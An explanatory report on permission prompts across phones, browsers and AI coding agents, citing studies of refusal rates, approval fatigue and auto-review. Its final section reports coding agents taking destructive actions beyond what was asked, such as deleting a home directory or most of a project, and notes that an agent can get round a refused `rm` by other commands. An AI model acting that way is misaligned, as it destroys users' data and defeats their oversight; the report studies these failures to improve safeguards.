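People refuse far less often when they answer real prompts. In *Exploring decision making with Android’s runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys*, Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues (2017) followed 157 people in the United States for six weeks on their own phones, which ran Android 6.0 or later. A research app asked participants for their reasons just after many of their decisions. They refused 16% of 2,676 requests, and about half the participants refused at least once.

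*A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) repeated the approach with 1,719 people in ten countries and regions, for 30 days each. Participants refused permission in 16.7% of 36,152 decisions, nearly the same rate as in the earlier study. The rate ranged from 12% in the United States to 25% in Argentina and 33% in Hong Kong, where the sample was small. Women had refused about twice as often as men in the earlier study, but in the larger one women refused 18% of the time and men 16%.

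The 60% in the prediction study probably differs because people were judging different things. That study concentrated on frequent requests, and over half of its questions were about the names of nearby Wi-Fi networks, which can reveal a person's location. A real prompt often appears when someone has just opened an app or tapped a feature, and refusing may stop that app or feature from working.

The 16% may also be somewhat low. Both research apps used an Android accessibility service to read the permission dialogs on the screen, and people who are careful about their data may not install such an app. In the larger study, 2,207 people left before the 30 days ended.

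People's reasons for allowing or refusing a permission mostly concerned what the app was for. In the study by Bonné and colleagues, where people could choose several reasons, the most common reasons for allowing a request were wanting to use a feature that needed it (68% of grants) and trusting the developer (32%). The three most common reasons for refusing, each chosen in 40% to 41% of refusals, were that the app shouldn't need the permission, that it would probably work without it, and that the person could always grant it later. People said they wanted the permission screen to go away in only 10% of grants and 13% of refusals, although they may not like to admit this.

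People were also more likely to refuse requests they didn't expect. Cao and colleagues asked people just after a decision whether they had expected the request, and found that they had refused 27% of unexpected requests and 12% of expected ones. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for the permission type, the app and the person. This fits contextual integrity, but an expected request can still be unsafe. For example, a fake photo editor could request access to photos without surprising anyone.

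### Developers' explanations

iOS lets developers add a sentence to the prompt explaining why the app wants the data. Tan, Nguyen and colleagues (2014), in *The effect of developer-specified explanations for permission requests on smartphone user behavior*, tested such explanations online with 772 smartphone users and six kinds of data. People were more likely to approve requests that had an explanation, whatever it said. At the time, only 19% of the permission requests in about 4,000 iOS apps included one. Apple has since made the text compulsory for sensitive data.

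If an uninformative explanation raises approval rates as much as an informative one, the increase doesn't mean that people understand more. An explanation may simply make a request look more legitimate, which would help dishonest developers too.

Android apps can show their own explanation screen before the system's prompt. Cao and colleagues found that people refused 7.1% of requests that followed an explanation and 15.4% of the others. But many of these screens have a "Not now" button, and if the user taps it, the app may never bring up the system's prompt. The researchers found 540 such refusals in English alone and left them out of the refusal rate. The 7.1% represents about 128 refusals out of 1,804 explanations. Adding the 540 to both the refusals and the total would raise the rate to roughly 28%, nearly twice the rate for unexplained requests. This figure is approximate because some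 people may have tapped "Not now" repeatedly. Still, the explanations may have moved refusals to an earlier screen without persuading anyone.

In a more recent experiment, the reason given for a location request had no measurable effect on people's choices. Berke and Johnson (2026), in *Approximate vs Precise*, showed 2,579 Android users in the United States mock location prompts for a wallpaper app, a local news app and a ride-sharing app. The prompts gave no reason, a detailed reason, a vague one, or one that mentioned advertising. Only 32% could later identify the reason they had seen for the ride-sharing app, and even among them the reason made no difference.

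The results of the two experiments may differ because people have become used to explanations since 2014, or because the kind of app made the need for location obvious. Wording may matter more for less obvious requests. Elbitar and colleagues examined over 9,500 popular Android apps. According to CISPA, a German information security research center, their work suggests that developers can expect more approvals if they say specifically what the access is for.

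### Narrower grants

Apple and Google have both added options between a full grant and a refusal:

| Option | iOS | Android |
|---|---|---|
| Location only while using the app | iOS 8 (2014) | Android 10 (2019) |
| Only this time | iOS 13 (2019) | Android 11 (2020) |
| Approximate location | iOS 14 (2020) | Android 12 (2021) |
| Selected photos | iOS 14 (2020) | Android 14 (2023) |

The first option partly answers the objection to first-use prompts. It lets the bus app find the nearest stop but not follow the user at night, with no further prompts. About 11% of participants in Cao and colleagues' study had Android 10, and they limited two thirds of their location grants to times when the app was in use. They refused location about as often as people with older versions (17% versus 15%), so people seem to have chosen the option more in place of full grants than in place of refusals.

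Some people also wanted one-time grants before Android offered them. After 24% of grants, people said they would have preferred to give the permission temporarily, and they were more likely to say so when they felt uncomfortable about the decision. But with one-time grants the prompt reappears, and people could become habituated to it in an app they use every day.

People seem to use the choice between precise and approximate location sensibly. Among those who allowed access in an experiment by Berke and Johnson, 91% chose precise location for a ride-sharing app and 71% chose approximate location for a news app. But 57% of all participants gave a wallpaper app some access to their location, which it had no obvious need for. The apps and phones were imaginary, so participants may have been less careful than usual. The experiment's prompts also had no preselected answer, whereas real prompts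 default to precise location. Android shows the two choices side by side, but iOS puts the approximate option behind a small toggle in the corner.

Approximate location provides less privacy where fewer people live. Android used to place people within a grid of squares two kilometers wide, and a rural square might contain only a handful of users. Clifford and Rulhania announced that Android 17 would use larger areas in less populated places.

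Android 17 also has a contact picker, similar to the selected photos option. An app sees only the contacts the user picks, and it can request just one field, such as phone numbers, according to Android Authority. Developers might otherwise keep requesting the whole address book, so Google is also changing its store rules. According to Malwarebytes' *Android 17 ends all-or-nothing access to your contacts* (2026), only apps that can't work without full access will be able to request it.

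### Expiry and reminders

Since Android 11, Android has automatically removed permissions from unused apps, which corrects old decisions without prompting the user. This inconveniences users little, since an app can request the permission again when they return to it. But it has no effect on apps that people open regularly. In the 2015 study, the apps that used permissions most often in the background included Facebook, Facebook Messenger and Google Maps.

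Since iOS 13, the iPhone has occasionally shown users a map of where an app has recorded their location in the background and asked whether to keep allowing it. This second prompt has an advantage over the original permission request because the user can see what the app did with the permission.

Other reminders work only if users look for them. Android has a privacy dashboard that lists recent uses of sensitive permissions, and Apple's App Privacy Report shows which data apps have used and which internet domains they have contacted. *A Big Step Forward?* (2025) describes focus groups with twelve iPhone users, which suggested that Apple's report had limited practical value. Participants wanted to know why an app had accessed their data and what the domains were. Twelve people are too few to show how common these complaints are, but users who looked at Android's old permission list also lacked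 developers' reasons for the access.

An on-screen indicator is easier to notice. Android 17's new location indicator appears whenever a non-system app reads the user's location, and tapping it shows which apps have done so recently. It should cover the many cases the old GPS icon missed. However, users who notice the indicator can't take back a location the app has already sent to someone else.

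### A prompt that most people refuse

Prompts for location and photos usually offer the user something in return, such as a map or a picture in a message, but the prompt required by Apple's App Tracking Transparency generally does not. Since iOS 14.5, released in April 2021, an app must show this prompt before it tracks a person across other companies' apps and websites, usually for advertising. The user can choose "Ask App Not to Track" or "Allow." Most industry estimates of the refusal rate have been above half, though they vary, partly because some count people who never saw the prompt. The refusal rate for ordinary Android permissions is about 16%.

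Apple's design encourages refusal in several ways. The prompt describes the practice as "tracking," which people dislike, rather than as "relevant ads." The option to refuse is worded as a request, so it doesn't sound drastic. Apple also forbids developers from withholding features from people who refuse, which removes the most common reason for allowing other permissions.

Apple also reversed the default for ad tracking. Before 2021, apps could read the phone's advertising identifier, a code that lets companies recognize the same device in different apps, unless the user turned on a setting to limit tracking, which only a minority did. Now apps can't read the identifier unless the user agrees, and users can refuse all such requests with a single setting, without seeing any prompts.

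Apple changed the default, the wording and the need for a prompt at the same time, so the results can't show how much each contributed. They do suggest that approval rates for other permissions depend heavily on what people expect to lose by refusing. When a user refuses, iOS can withhold the identifier, but it can't fully prevent a company from recognizing the phone by other details, so Apple has to rely partly on its rules for developers.

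### Whether prompts in context work better

Neither Bonné and colleagues nor Cao and colleagues had a comparison group that still used the installation list. The case for runtime prompts therefore depends on comparing different studies, and is stronger for some outcomes than others.

There is fairly good evidence that people pay more attention to runtime prompts than to Android's permission list. Only 17% of people looked at the list in the 2012 study by Felt and colleagues, while a runtime prompt requires an answer. People also refused unexpected requests more than twice as often as expected ones, so at least some of them must have taken in something about the request rather than tapping by reflex. They also seem to know more about what an app needs when a prompt appears than they did at installation. Cao and colleagues asked people right after installing an app which permissions it would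 need. For each of six common permissions, at least three quarters of the predicted requests never came. When a prompt did appear later, people said they had expected it 72% of the time. Some of them may have found the request obvious only in hindsight, and some predicted requests may never have come because people didn't use the feature that needed the permission.

Users who pay attention to a permission prompt may still not understand it. *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) combined permission settings from 4,636 Android users with 20 interviews and surveys of 1,559 people. Very few participants could tell from the information the system provided what a group of permissions covered.

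That may explain some of the regret people feel. Just after granting a permission, participants in the study by Bonné and colleagues said they minded 10% of the time. When asked at the end of the study about permissions that apps on their phones already had, they were "not at all comfortable" with 29%. The final survey covered different grants, some from before the study, so the increase doesn't mean that people changed their minds about a fifth of their decisions. The survey also described the data more concretely, asking, for example, about an app seeing the user's photos where the prompt had mentioned only storage. People may have learned only then what they had agreed to. The installation list has no matching figure, so it isn't clear whether runtime prompts reduced regret.

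The prompt's timing is a weakness when it comes to controlling actual data access. Background services on Android can't show permission prompts, so users always decide while an app is in front of them. In the 2015 study, however, over three quarters of sensitive accesses happened when the app was out of sight. Once a user grants full access, the prompt does nothing to limit those accesses. Allowing access only while the app is in use does limit them, even if the user chose that option without much thought. The size of the improvement is unknown, because the study's counts are from 2014, before most of these restrictions came to Android, and none of the later studies here repeated the counts.

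Runtime prompts may also affect access by changing what developers request. A developer who drops an unnecessary permission can now spare users an interruption and avoid a possible refusal. Some users go further than refusing and remove the app. In the study by Bonné and colleagues, participants cited discomfort with permission requests for 4% of the removals they explained, and about 15% of participants cited it at least once.

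These studies did not measure the catch rate, because none of them planted harmful requests or checked which real requests were harmful. They compared users' answers with their expectations, comfort or stated wishes, but a user can be comfortable giving their contacts to an app that sells that data.

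## Browser sandboxes, website permissions and access through file pickers

A phone runs apps that its owner chose to install, but a browser runs code from every site its user opens, including sites the user has never heard of. Most pages contain JavaScript, the web's main programming language, and the browser runs it without a prompt. This is reasonably safe because the code can access very little.

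### What a page can reach

Modern browsers divide their work among processes that the operating system keeps apart. In Chrome, a "renderer" process runs the page's code. A separate browser process, which has the user's normal rights, draws the address bar and handles files and devices. On Windows, the renderer has a security token, like any program under User Account Control, but its token grants almost no rights. According to the design documents of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, Windows would open almost no existing resource for a program with that token. The browser process therefore opens almost everything the renderer uses and passes it to the renderer. Firefox is divided similarly, and its maker, Mozilla, aims to route all of a page's file access through a trusted parent process.

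Browsers also enforce the same-origin policy, which prevents code from one site from reading another site's pages or stored data. A recipe site, for example, can't read the email open in the next tab. Since 2018, Chrome on desktop computers has reinforced this rule by running different sites in different processes.

Within these limits, a page can do calculations, draw in its own part of the window, store some data and use the network without a prompt. It can still drain the battery or imitate a bank's login form, which is partly why phishing warnings exist. But it has no general access to the user's files, camera, microphone or location. A browser needs prompts only when a page requests an exception to its sandbox, whereas Windows needed one for each installer because an approved installer could change the whole machine.

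### From loading to location

Suppose someone visits a hardware chain's website to find the nearest store. The page's code draws a map and a list of stores before any permission prompt appears. When the user clicks "Near me," the code calls the browser's location function.

The renderer can't look up the location, so it passes the request to the browser process, which checks whether the user has already answered for this site. If not, it displays a prompt with the site's address. If the user allows the request, the browser gets the location from the operating system and gives it to the page. If the user refuses, the page receives an error and can show a box for typing a postcode instead.

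Chrome for Developers' *Changes to location permissions in Chrome on Windows* describes two separate permissions: the user decides whether a website may have the location, and Windows controls whether Chrome may. The user's answer to the website's request covers only that site and only location, so another website would have to make its own request, and the first would still need permission to use the microphone.

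### When choosing a file grants access to it

Suppose the user wants to send the store a photo of a broken hinge. Clicking "Choose file" opens a dialog that the page doesn't control. The dialog lists the user's files, but the page can't read the list. When the user picks the photo, the browser gives the page only that file.

Picking a file grants access to it, so no further prompt is necessary. The grant covers only that file and adds no work, since the user had to pick one anyway. Habituation is also less of a problem, because users have to decide which file they want, whereas they can click "Allow" without reading the prompt.

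Felt and colleagues recommended such trusted interface elements for many phone permissions. *User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012), published the same year, describes how an operating system could offer them for cameras, location, text messages, the clipboard and other resources. In this design, the system supplies a button, called an access control gadget, and the app places it on its own screen. When the user presses the camera button, the system takes a photo and gives it to the app. The app never controls the camera, so it can't wait and take the picture later, when the phone is pointing at something else. For a video, access lasts from one press of the record button to the next.

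A dishonest app might try to trick people into pressing the button, so the system has to enforce several conditions:

- The app can't change the button's appearance or cover it. The button must be opaque, and the system turns it off if anything hides part of it.
- The button works only after it has been fully visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds. Otherwise an app could make it appear under the user's finger just before a tap.
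- Only input from a real mouse, keyboard, touchscreen or microphone counts, so an app can't press the button itself.
- By default, only the outermost app or page can include the button. An advertisement on a news site could otherwise obtain the location of a reader who meant to share it with the newspaper.

An app can still draw a perfect copy of the button, but pressing the copy grants nothing.

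Roesner and colleagues built a prototype and adapted Microsoft Word to it with about 145 lines of code. To estimate the security benefit, they collected 631 known security flaws in Chrome and Firefox. They judged that their design would have eliminated 36 of the 44 Chrome flaws and 25 of the 26 Firefox flaws that involved access to users' data and devices. Those 61 flaws are only about 10% of the total. Memory errors, violations of the same-origin policy and other holes in the browser's isolation made up 61% of Chrome's flaws and 71% of Firefox's. Their design wouldn't fix those, so browser makers still have to find and repair them.

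The design also fits what people already assume. In a survey of 186 people, most of them men and nearly all smartphone users, most respondents thought apps couldn't use a resource until the user pressed the relevant button, and that apps shouldn't be able to. In fact, Android apps could then use their permissions at any time.

### Where pickers fall short

A picker works only when the user knows which resource the task needs and is there to choose it. Someone looking for the one contract that mentions a certain supplier can't pick it from a dialog, because they don't yet know which file it is. A web page saved on a computer may load images from other files, and these will be missing if the user picks only the page. Some browsers let a site request a whole folder, which solves this problem but may also give the site files the user has forgotten about.

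Roesner and colleagues went through the features of 100 popular Android apps in 2011 and found that 91 needed sensitive resources only in response to something the user did, so a button could give them all the access they needed. Scheduled permissions, such as one for a nightly backup, and ready-made displays of calendars or messages would have covered four more. The remaining five needed permanent access because they had to react to events such as an incoming text message.

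Roesner and colleagues counted the access that apps' features required, not what the apps did, and they set aside uses such as advertising. Their result can therefore be consistent with the finding by Wijesekera and colleagues that apps mostly read sensitive data while out of sight, because much of the background access on phones may have been unnecessary. The sample Roesner and colleagues used also came from 2011 and consisted of phone apps, which tend to do small jobs while someone is watching.

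A user can press even a well-protected button without understanding the result. Roesner and colleagues give the example of a tic-tac-toe game that uses location buttons as its circles. A picker, like any trusted button, also can't control what a site does with the data afterwards.

### Too many notification requests

Websites can also request permission to send notifications, short messages that appear even when the site isn't open. These are useful for chat or breaking news, but many site owners saw them as a way to bring visitors back and requested permission as soon as the page loaded.

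Bilogrevic, Engedy and colleagues (2021) found in *“Shhh...be quiet!” Reducing the Unwanted Interruptions of Notification Permission Prompts on Chrome* that notifications accounted for 74% of all permission prompts in Chrome in March 2020. Across the more than 800 million prompts they analyzed, people approved 10% on desktop computers and 21% on Android. The Android prompt blocked the page until the user responded, while the desktop prompt could stay open unanswered. The average Android user refused 54% of prompts and ignored 3%, whereas the average desktop user refused 15% and ignored 36%. Forcing people to respond seems to have produced mostly refusals, although the difference may also reflect the different sites people visit on phones.

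Firefox's acceptance rate was even lower. Mozilla reported that in one month its users saw 1.45 billion notification prompts and accepted 23.66 million, or about one in sixty. They clicked "Not Now" about 500 million times. Letting sites ask again on later visits added few acceptances, since about 85% came from people who had never clicked "Not Now" on that site.

People responded quite differently when the prompt followed a click, key press or other action of theirs. Existing users accepted 24% of first-time prompts of this kind, and new users accepted 56%. Firefox 72, released in January 2020, began requiring such an action before showing a notification prompt. Without one, Firefox shows only a small icon in the address bar that the user can click to see the request. Mozilla also replaced "Not Now" with "Never" as the standard way to refuse.

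A site that waits for a click may have its own "Notify me" button, and people who press it have already decided to allow notifications. The higher acceptance rates therefore don't show that people had started to read prompts more carefully. The rule still helps, because users lose few notifications they want and avoid many interruptions.

The rule mainly burdened developers. In Mozilla's *Require user gestures for push notifications*, an engineer noted that fewer than 1% of sites made their requests after a user action, so nearly all would have to change. The rule is also fairly easy to satisfy, because any click counts, even one unrelated to notifications. A click on the camera button designed by Roesner and colleagues is much better evidence of what the user wants.

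### Showing unwanted prompts quietly

Google tried to predict which notification requests people would refuse and to make only those less intrusive. On desktop computers, Chrome's quiet prompt was a crossed-out bell in the address bar. On Android, it was a small bar that left the page usable. Notifications stayed off unless the user opened the quiet prompt and allowed them.

Google first tested five quiet designs for notification requests on small random groups of pre-release Chrome users. Approvals fell by 79% to 98% compared with the ordinary prompt. Using these designs for every request would therefore have stopped most people from turning on notifications they wanted.

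Bilogrevic and colleagues instead used the quiet prompt in two situations. Chrome switched to it for users who had refused three notification requests in a row within 28 days. Chrome also used the quiet prompt on a list of sites with especially high refusal rates, about 500 for desktop and 2,000 for Android. On the listed sites, 30% of users still saw the ordinary prompt, so Google could tell if a site had improved and take it off the list.

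They tested the combination for ten days on more than 40 million users of the standard version of Chrome, half of whom saw only ordinary prompts. These are the average shares of prompts per user:

| Response | Desktop, ordinary only | Desktop, with quieting | Android, ordinary only | Android, with quieting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 10% | 9.8% | 20.1% | 19.1% |
| Refused | 14.5% | 11.5% | 56.1% | 38.5% |
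| Ignored | 39.6% | 44.4% | 4% | 20% |

On Android, most of the drop in refusals was matched by a rise in ignored prompts. People no longer had to tap "Block" to get back to the page. The experiment was randomized and very large, so the quieter prompts almost certainly caused the change.

The loss of approvals was small. The researchers put it at no more than 5%, which is right for the average Android user, but the average website's approval rate on Android fell by about 9%, from 29.8% to 27.1%. The experiment didn't test whether people who saw fewer prompts became more careful with the prompts they still saw.

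### Predictions and hidden requests

The two rules affected few requests, so Google replaced the three-refusals rule with a machine-learning model that runs on the user's device. *Don't Interrupt Me* (Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model predicts whether someone will allow a notification or location request. It considers the user's recent answers, the number of prompts they have seen, and whether they clicked or typed in the five seconds before the request, but not which site made it. Chrome uses the model only for people who have seen at least four ordinary prompts in the past 28 days, and it still shows some ordinary prompts so that the model has new answers to learn from.

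In June 2023, Chrome consulted the model for 43% of notification requests and 24% of location requests on desktop computers. It quieted 96% of those notification requests and 81% of those location requests. Users allowed only about 1% of the quieted requests, which Harbach and colleagues report as 99% precision.

That number makes the model look better than it is, because requests that people don't notice are counted as unwanted. Google tuned the model so that people would have allowed at most 5% of the quieted requests if they had seen the ordinary prompt. If the true share is 5 in 100, and hiding the prompt cuts approvals by 79%, as the best of the early designs did, people would approve only about one request in 100. Measured precision would then be 99%, even though four people missed something they wanted. Google has since redesigned the quiet prompt, so the real loss may be smaller.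 Harbach and colleagues acknowledge that lower visibility probably explains the difference between the two figures.

They also surveyed 13,109 Chrome users in 156 countries just after a quiet prompt had appeared. About half (51%) hadn't noticed it. A quarter of those asked said they were very or extremely likely to allow the request, and only 40% picked a useful first step for doing so. These answers may overstate the problem, because only about 1.3% of the people invited began the survey, and people often say they would allow something but never do.

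Even so, 84% of the respondents who were asked found the feature at least moderately helpful, and 10% felt very or extremely uneasy about it. Among those who were at least moderately uneasy and explained why, the most common complaint was a lack of control.

Quieting notification requests seems worthwhile, since a wrong guess usually means someone misses a few messages and can turn notifications on later. Hiding a location request can do more harm, because a map may stop working without the user knowing why. In both cases, the browser withholds access when it guesses wrong. A model that granted permissions by prediction could expose data, so it would need much better evidence than a low approval rate for hidden requests.

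### Permission buttons in the page

Chrome also temporarily blocks a site's requests after a user has dismissed its prompt three times, at first for a week. A user who later wants to share their location may click the site's own location button and see nothing happen. To solve this, Google has developed buttons that a site places in its page but the browser controls, much as Roesner and colleagues proposed.

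Chrome for Developers' *Introducing the &lt;geolocation&gt; HTML element* (2026) describes the first of them, a location button that arrived in Chrome 144 in January 2026. The site can choose the button's colors and size within limits, but Chrome requires readable contrast and full opacity, and restricts tricks such as distorting the button. If the site doesn't yet have permission, clicking the button opens a prompt, even if the user has refused before. This is more cautious than the 2012 design, in which the click alone granted access, but the user still sees the prompt only after asking for the feature.

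The button for cameras and microphones took longer. Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026) contains Google's April request for approval to release it. There, Jan-Ivar Bruaroey asked whether sites could use the button to get permission before turning on the camera. Other browser makers had agreed to the idea of the button partly because Google had moved away from such advance requests. By May 11, Google had paused the launch and extended the trial, according to W3C TAG's *Media Capture Capability Elements (part of PEPC)*, a record of discussions in a technical review group for web standards. The button became available in Chrome 151, and Chrome Platform Status lists separate camera and microphone buttons for Chrome 153.

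Companies that tested an earlier version reported large improvements, mainly for people who had refused permission and then changed their minds. Viana and Le (2026) report in *Introducing the &lt;usermedia&gt; HTML element* that at Cisco about 10% of these people managed to grant access with the old prompts, compared with more than 65% with the button. Zoom had 46.9% fewer failures to turn on a camera or microphone, and Google Meet had 17% fewer complaints about microphones not working.

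The evidence varies in quality. Chrome for Developers' *Rethink web permissions* (2025) explains that Zoom gave the button to all its users on desktop Chrome and compared results before and after, so other changes might have contributed. ZapImóveis, a Brazilian property site, ran an A/B test, giving the button to only some users. Of those who had refused location access and later tried to use a feature that needed it, 54.4% granted it through the button. Among people who had trouble with the ordinary prompt the first time, the figure was 4.3%. None of these reports gives the number of users.

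The button probably helps people undo a refusal, since they previously had to search the browser's settings. But the companies measured success by how many people granted access, and all of them benefit when more people do. They didn't test whether the button helps people turn down requests from dishonest sites.

Developers may also be slow to adopt the location button. In Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2025), which proposed releasing the button, a reviewer mentioned concerns that its styling rules were too strict. At that point, only Chromium-based browsers supported it. Mozilla had responded favorably, and Apple's browser team hadn't taken a position. Sites can still trigger prompts from their own code, so a site that wants to interrupt its visitors can do so without the button.

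## Approval prompts in coding agents

A browser's location prompt can name what the website is requesting, because location is a single resource that the browser controls. Coding agents do much of their work by running shell commands, which can do nearly anything the user can. The agent's approval prompt shows the command, and the user has to work out what it would do.

### Once, for the session, or always

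Claude Code runs many read-only commands, such as `ls` and `grep`, without a prompt. For most other commands, the user can refuse, allow the command once, or give a longer-lasting approval. Products differ in how much the longer-lasting approval covers.

Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, lets the user approve a program for the rest of the session. GitHub warns that a user who does this for `rm ./this-file.txt`, which deletes one file, also lets Copilot run `rm -rf ./*`, which deletes everything in the folder.

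Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, gives more choices in its menu. According to VS Code's *Your first agent session*, the user can approve the exact command, every command that begins the same way, or all commands. The approval can last for the session, for the project or permanently. If the user approves all commands permanently, every later command runs without a prompt.

Claude Code offers a "don't ask again" option only when the prompt can show everything the saved rule would allow. If the user chooses it for several commands joined together, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needs approval, up to five.

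### Why a command is hard to judge

A command approved in a coding agent usually runs with the user's own rights unless a sandbox limits it, whereas permission to use a phone's camera covers only the camera. The agent's prompt is therefore more like one from User Account Control in Windows. However, Windows could show who had published an installer, while a command the agent has just written has no publisher to check.

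*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) describes a user who asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file. Codex proposed a long line of shell code that checked whether the file existed, printed an error if it didn't, made the replacement with `sed -i`, and then searched the file for both words. The only effect was to change a word, but the user would have had to understand the whole line to know that. One option in the approval prompt was to let Codex run `sed -i` without asking again, which would have let it rewrite any text file it could access.

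Short commands can be even harder to judge, because they contain so little to read. `python3 setup.py` runs whatever code is in `setup.py`. `cargo build`, the usual way to compile a Rust program, also runs scripts from outside packages that the project uses. If one of those packages is malicious, its script can read the user's login keys, and the prompt looks the same as it would if the package were safe.

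Approving a command that runs a script, such as `npm test`, means approving whatever the script contains when it runs. If the user has allowed file edits for the session and saved a rule allowing the command, the agent can change the script and run it without a prompt. To be sure the command was safe, the user would have to check the script, the files it calls and the packages those files use before each run.

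Refusing a command doesn't necessarily prevent its effect. If the user refuses `rm`, the agent can still delete the file with `unlink`, `find -delete` or a line of Python.

### What 290 reports show

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub. Of the reports, 158 described confirmed harm by an agent, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness with no demonstrated harm. The researchers left out cases where the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. They labeled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels.

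Among the incidents and attacks, 44% involved overwriting or otherwise changing files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project folder. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and instead deleted the user's home directory, which that symbol stands for in the shell. Of the cases where the researchers could tell whether recovery was possible, 40% involved permanent loss.

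Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had chosen to let actions run without prompts, a setting often called "YOLO mode." In 31, the prompt hadn't given the user enough information to decide. Six reports involved both problems. Mistakes by the model contributed to 168 reports, and weaknesses in the program around it to 218.

These counts can't show how well prompts work, because people rarely file a bug report about a command they refused. Zhong and colleagues conclude that excessive, uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything. That is plausible, though public reports are weak evidence of why people chose their settings. In one case, a user of Cursor, another coding tool, turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

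### How often users approve

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Users of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, approve requests at almost the same rate. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) analyzes one week of interactive sessions in Kiro's command-line version. Users saw a prompt before 15.8% of tool calls and approved 97.1% of the requests, so they refused about one in every 220 tool calls.

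These rates are a little higher than the 89% to 91% for User Account Control. They don't prove carelessness either, since Anthropic says most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

The rise from 93% to 97% is also ambiguous. Newer models may have proposed fewer bad commands, or the mix of users may have changed. But users were saving more allow rules, which should have removed routine commands from the prompts. If users had judged the remaining commands as carefully as before, the approval rate would probably have fallen.

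Anthropic's best evidence that users pay little attention to permission requests is that they reject only 3% of them, but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work. So users do object when they understand what they are shown and have a reason to. However, a plan is a draft, and users may reject it just to get a better one. A command is usually a small step in work they have already requested, so a much lower rejection rate for commands would make sense even if users read every one.

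### Allow rules that cover almost anything

Many users write rules to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created an allow rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as `python` or `node`.

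An interpreter runs whatever code it receives, so an agent that can run any `python` command can delete files, upload data or start other programs. Anthropic therefore considers the two kinds of rule essentially equivalent. Its wording does not make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that permits almost anything. If they are shares of those with rules, about a quarter of all users wrote such a rule.

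*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that even inside OpenAI, a "sizable minority" of Codex users allowed every command beginning with `python` to run outside the sandbox. One settings file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its restrictions turned off. A rule for `python` may not feel reckless to someone who has just approved a dozen harmless Python commands and doesn't want to be prompted for the next dozen.

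Some users turn off nearly all approval prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that does this, and 13.4% of Kiro sessions started with a similar setting.

Those figures make it harder to draw conclusions from the 290 reports. Automatic approval played a part in 28% of them, but if a quarter of all sessions ran without prompts, roughly that share of the reports would involve automatic approval even if prompts prevented nothing. The figures come from different products and periods, so they don't show that prompts are useless. To estimate the risk of turning prompts off, researchers would also need to count the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

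### One dangerous command each

Anthropic measured the catch rate by planting harmful requests in a coding study. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts.

Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text was different, so approving it did no damage. The research company recorded whether the tester approved. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a second model reviews tool calls in the user's place. Its published totals give this breakdown:

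| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89%. With this many testers, chance alone would probably not shift their figure by more than about two percentage points.

The testers would also have added little as a second check on auto mode. They caught 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% of those it missed, although that 5% is just six commands. Requiring both to approve every command would have raised the catch rate from 89% to 89.6%.

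Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous prompt at random, so the testers who got past 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

About 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on, so repetition can't explain most of the failures. Some testers may not have understood the command, and others may not have read it. The prevalence effect could have contributed too, since each tester saw only one dangerous command.

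The setting probably made people less careful than they would be at work. Nothing in the test environment belonged to them, and they might have assumed that a company running a study wouldn't let them destroy anything important. In the 2007 study of bank certificate warnings, people who used their own passwords overrode the warning 17 percentage points less often than participants overall. If real stakes raised the catch rate by 20 percentage points, testers would still have missed about two thirds of the commands.

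In another way, the test may have been too easy. The planted command replaced one the agent had chosen for the task, so it may have looked out of place. When an agent overreaches in real work, the harmful command often looks like a sensible next step. For example, an agent at Anthropic that was asked to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a project) prepared to delete the copies on a shared server, though the user may have meant only the local ones.

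Anthropic was also comparing its own product with the alternative, in an announcement explaining why that product would become the default. It didn't publish the list of commands, and a different list could have changed both catch rates. It also didn't say how many harmless commands the testers and auto mode refused in the experiment, which makes the catch rates harder to judge.

These problems can't easily explain a gap as large as 75 points. The experiment is good evidence that people who are busy with a task and aren't expecting danger miss most dangerous commands. It is much weaker evidence about a developer working on a company's live systems who knows the damage a mistake could do.

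### When people know what to look for

People do far better when they expect threats. In an online game by the software consultant Alex Wauters, players approve or refuse an agent's commands against the clock. Wauters (2026) analyzed 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player caught roughly two thirds of them.

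How often players missed a threat depended on its type:

| Type of threat | Example | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious destruction | `rm -rf /`, which tries to delete everything | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the system | Adding a hidden scheduled task | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running untrusted code | Installing a package with a deceptively similar name | 33.4% |
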